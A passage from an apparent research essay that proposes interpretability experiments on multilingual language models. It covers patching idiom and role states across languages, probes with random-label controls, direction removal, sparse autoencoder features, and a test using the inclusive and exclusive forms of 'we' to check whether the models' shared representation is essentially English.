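| Dying | Kicking a pail | Dying | Dying | The figurative meaning has a shared form |
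| Dying | Kicking a pail | Dying | Unclear | The English idiom leads to the shared concept DIE, the French one does not |
| Kicking a bucket | Kicking a pail | Dying | Breaking a pipe | The copied states hold only the literal readings |
| Unclear | Kicking a pail | Dying | Unclear | The figurative meaning is specific to each language, or not in one state |
| Dying | Dying | Dying | Dying | Something other than the idiom suggests death |
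| Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The prompt cannot make use of the copied states |

If the donor sentence mentions an old man in hospital, the copied state might convey illness or death no matter what the man kicks, and the near-twin is there to detect this false success. The paraphrase checks whether the prompt can elicit a definition from a state copied from "died". If it can't, it is unlikely to do better with an idiom, and a failure on the idiom would not show that the state lacks the idiom's meaning.

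In the fourth row, the word-level and spread-out hypotheses again make the same prediction. Repeating the test with an English prompt for the English idiom and a French prompt for the French one would distinguish them. If the definitions are then correct, each idiom's meaning fits into one state, but in a form that is usable only in the idiom's own language.

The outcome in the third row would be the easiest to get by accident, because Oh and colleagues' results suggest that the figurative reading becomes dominant only at the word after the idiom. The experimenter should therefore also copy from that word, and sweep the layers at both positions. If the definition changed from literal to figurative during the sweep, that would show when the figurative meaning becomes available to another language.

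Averaging could make the test stronger. The Spanish "estirar la pata" ("to stretch the leg") also means "to die". Averaging the model's states for the English, French and Spanish idioms would weaken the representations of the bucket, the pipe and the leg but preserve any shared representation of dying. If the model gave a better definition from this mean than from the state for any one idiom, that would be strong evidence that the idioms share a representation of their figurative meaning.

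#### Definition or translation?

Asking for a definition is a safer way to show that the meaning is shared than asking for a translation. If the prompt asks for a German translation, the model might use a direct link, learned from a dictionary, between "kick the bucket" and "ins Gras beißen" ("to bite into the grass"). But translation can show whether the copied state carries the idiom's flippant tone as well as its meaning. It does if the model regularly gives the plain verb "sterben" ("to die") for "he died" but "ins Gras beißen" for the English idiom.

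Dumas and colleagues scored each generated definition by comparing it with reference definitions. They used two baselines, the definitions of other concepts and the bare word in place of a definition. The second baseline is needed because a model could otherwise score well just by repeating "Eimer" ("bucket") if the reference for a literal reading contains that word. For idioms, one could also adapt Oh and colleagues' two sets of words, one for each reading, to German. The model should be able to define the chosen idioms in both source languages without a patch.

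### One position or many

The role-reversal and idiom-exchange experiments each copy a single state, but a sentence's meaning could be stored in many places. If a role-reversed state copied at the full stop has no effect on the output, the state may not encode the roles, or the model may attend to "perro" and "gato" instead. Three versions of the patch can distinguish these cases.

In the simplest version, the experimenter replaces only the state at the full stop with the donor's, and later tokens can still attend to the whole Spanish sentence. In the second, the experimenter replaces the states at every token of the sentence. The third makes the same replacement but lets later tokens attend only to the full stop. The experimenter blocks the sentence's other positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights, which makes their weights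 zero.

| Version | If one state holds the event | If the content is spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop replaced, everything readable | Mixed, since the new state competes with the old words | The target's own roles |
| All tokens replaced, everything readable | The donor's roles | The donor's roles |
| All tokens replaced, only the full stop readable | The donor's roles | Close to guessing |

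These predictions are for a donor in the same language. The third version is decisive because it leaves the one compact state as the only source. If the roles survive it with a Spanish donor but not a Japanese one, the event fits into one state but has a language-specific form.

Blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and it might fail for that reason alone. A fair comparison would block the same number of tokens in an irrelevant sentence nearby. The experimenter should also ask an easier question, such as which animals appear. If the model can still name them but can only guess which one is chasing, the representation at the full stop includes the animals but not their roles. Other single positions should be tested too, because the event might be represented at the verb or at the first word after the sentence.

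The version that replaces all tokens needs the most caution when the donor is in another language. Patching at the first layer amounts to typing the Japanese sentence into the Spanish prompt, and a multilingual model can probably answer a Spanish question about a Japanese sentence. Even after a patch in the middle layers, later layers might still process the states as Japanese. Success would therefore show that the information is present, but not that it has a language-independent form. Averaging across translations cannot fix this, because their tokens do not line up.

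A smaller exchange could test whether the languages share the scattered pieces of a sentence's meaning. In the Japanese sentence "inu o neko ga oikakeru" ("the cat chases the dog"), the particle "o" marks the dog as the one chased. The experimenter could copy the model's state at "o" into a Spanish prompt at "perro" and see whether the model stops treating the dog as the chaser. Repeating the test with a matching Japanese sentence in which "ga" marks the dog as the agent would check whether the copying itself disrupts the model. If only the state from "o" changed the answer, Japanese and Spanish would share the link between a word and its role, even if they had no shared representation of the whole event.

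### Probes and sparse features

Training a probe to identify the chaser from English, German and Chinese states and testing it on Japanese ones would be easier than any of these patches, but the probe could rely on more shortcuts. Denning and colleagues point out that noun order and the presence of "by" are enough to work out the roles in simple active and passive sentences, so they used twelve constructions, including "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to". They trained a classifier on ten constructions to decide whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones, then tested it on the other two, in all 66 combinations.

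Accuracy on hidden states was mostly below 0.6 (chance is 0.5). In GPT-2's best layer it ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were held out, so testing only one or two combinations might have suggested either complete failure or near-perfect success. A test across languages should hold out constructions as well as languages.

The same classifier did better with attention weights. One head in BERT reached 0.79, and the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions. Roles may thus be easier to find in attention weights than in any single hidden state, as the spread-out hypothesis would suggest. However, BERT processes text in both directions, and Denning and colleagues did not test attention heads in the other models. Their hidden-state test also required a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences match, which is harder than naming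 the agent of one sentence, so the low scores don't prove that the roles are missing.

#### Control labels and removal

In the version of the random-label control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, the labels are random but consistent. Here, each sentence would get a random label, and its translations would get the same one. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising individual sentences. What counts is its selectivity:

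selectivity = accuracy on roles − accuracy on random labels.

A hypothetical probe that scores 0.85 on roles in Japanese and 0.80 on random labels has a selectivity of only 0.05. It may have matched each Japanese sentence to its translation in the training data and reproduced its label. That would still be evidence that translations produce similar states in the model, but not that the model has a general way of marking the chaser. Testing on animals and verbs that were absent from training would further guard against this.

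To see whether the model uses what the probe found, the experimenter can remove it. If u is the probe's direction, rescaled to length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · u) u.

Suppose the direction u is estimated from English, German and Chinese. If removing u makes the model confuse chaser and chased in Japanese, but it can still name both animals, then the model relies on the same direction in Japanese. Removing random directions with a similar amount of variation should not cause this confusion. However, according to Zhang and McCoy, the agent's identity takes up as many directions as the word vectors themselves, so a test with many different nouns would have to remove a whole subspace rather than a single direction.

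#### What overlapping features add

A sparse autoencoder can show what kind of information two languages share, which a probe's accuracy cannot. The most useful discovery would be a feature that, in both English and Japanese, is active when the dog is chasing and inactive when the dog is being chased. Counting shared features isn't enough, because they may represent the words and not who is chasing whom. That is probably the case if the English sentence shares 60 active features with its Japanese translation and also 60 with the Japanese sentence that reverses the roles.

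A component found in two languages may not do the same thing in both. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) checks for this in attention heads involved in subject–verb agreement. It selects the 20 heads with the largest patching effects in each language, then compares how the heads on both lists distribute their attention. An equivalent check for a role feature would be to activate it in each language and see whether it changes the answer in the same way.

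The autoencoder never reproduces a state exactly, and whatever it misses is invisible to this analysis. The error can be larger than the difference of interest. For two states of equal length with cosine c, the distance between them, as a fraction of that length, is

√(2 − 2c).

In some of the models that Holmström and colleagues studied, random pairs of states had an average cosine of about 0.99, so the distance between them was only about 14% of their length. The states for two sentences that differ only in their roles would probably be even closer. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, the autoencoder's error was 4–10% of the state's length for Gemma 3 4B and 27–55% for Qwen3.5 9B. Unless the error is mainly in what all states have in common, an autoencoder like Qwen's could lose the roles entirely, so their absence from its features would not show that the model's states lack them.

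Another experiment in that paper shows how hard it is to interpret the effects of removing features from a donor state. Qian and Scherrer counted a feature as specific to a sentence if it was active in fewer than 90% of the successful runs. When they removed these features from Gemma's donor states, translations improved by 4.60 points at layer 16 but got worse by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 at layer 28. They infer that sentence-specific features start to matter at layer 17.

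The timing fits their other results, but lost content can't explain the size of the later drop. An average donor, which also lacks the content of any particular sentence, did better than the intact matched donor in those late layers. The edited state was probably unlike anything the model normally produces. An experiment on roles should therefore replace one role's feature with the other's, rather than just delete it.

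### Is the shared form English?

All these tests could succeed even if the shared form were essentially English. Checking for this requires a meaning that some languages mark routinely and English doesn't. Vietnamese has two common words for "we", "chúng ta" when it includes the listener and "chúng tôi" when it doesn't. Indonesian makes the same distinction with "kita" and "kami". If a model reduced sentences to what English "we" expresses, it would lose this distinction when translating from Vietnamese to Indonesian.

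The donors would be Vietnamese sentences such as "we are leaving", one with each word, and the target prompt would ask for an Indonesian translation or a description of who is leaving. Again with invented numbers:

| Donor | Probability of "kami" if the distinction survives | Probability of "kami" if only English "we" survives |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, listener excluded | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Vietnamese, listener included | 0.20 | 0.50 |
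| English "we" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| English "we, but not you" | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Malay and Tagalog would be poor donors because both also use "kami", which the model could copy. The last row checks that the prompt can express the difference.

If the distinction survives, the shared form contains more than an English "we". It might still be closer to English than to other languages, or resemble the English phrase "we, but not you". Measuring a bias toward English requires comparing models trained on different mixes of languages, which could be Llama 3 (mostly English), Baichuan 2 (mainly Chinese) and mGPT (balanced). *Separating Syntax from Language* found that most patching effects in mGPT were weak, so the test should include only sentences that each model translates correctly without a patch.

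In each model, the experimenter would compare English donor states with donor states averaged over several other languages. The English states should also be averaged, over the same number of paraphrases, because averaging reduces noise and would otherwise give the other languages an advantage. If the training mixture causes the lean toward one language, English donors should do best in Llama, Chinese donors should do best in Baichuan, and neither should have an advantage in mGPT.

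English donors might also do best in all three models because of how the test sentences are produced. Researchers often write them in English and then translate them, as they did for the word-order experiments, and translations tend to keep the distinctions and phrasing of the original. Some of the sentences should therefore be written first in Vietnamese, Turkish or Japanese, then translated into English and the other languages.
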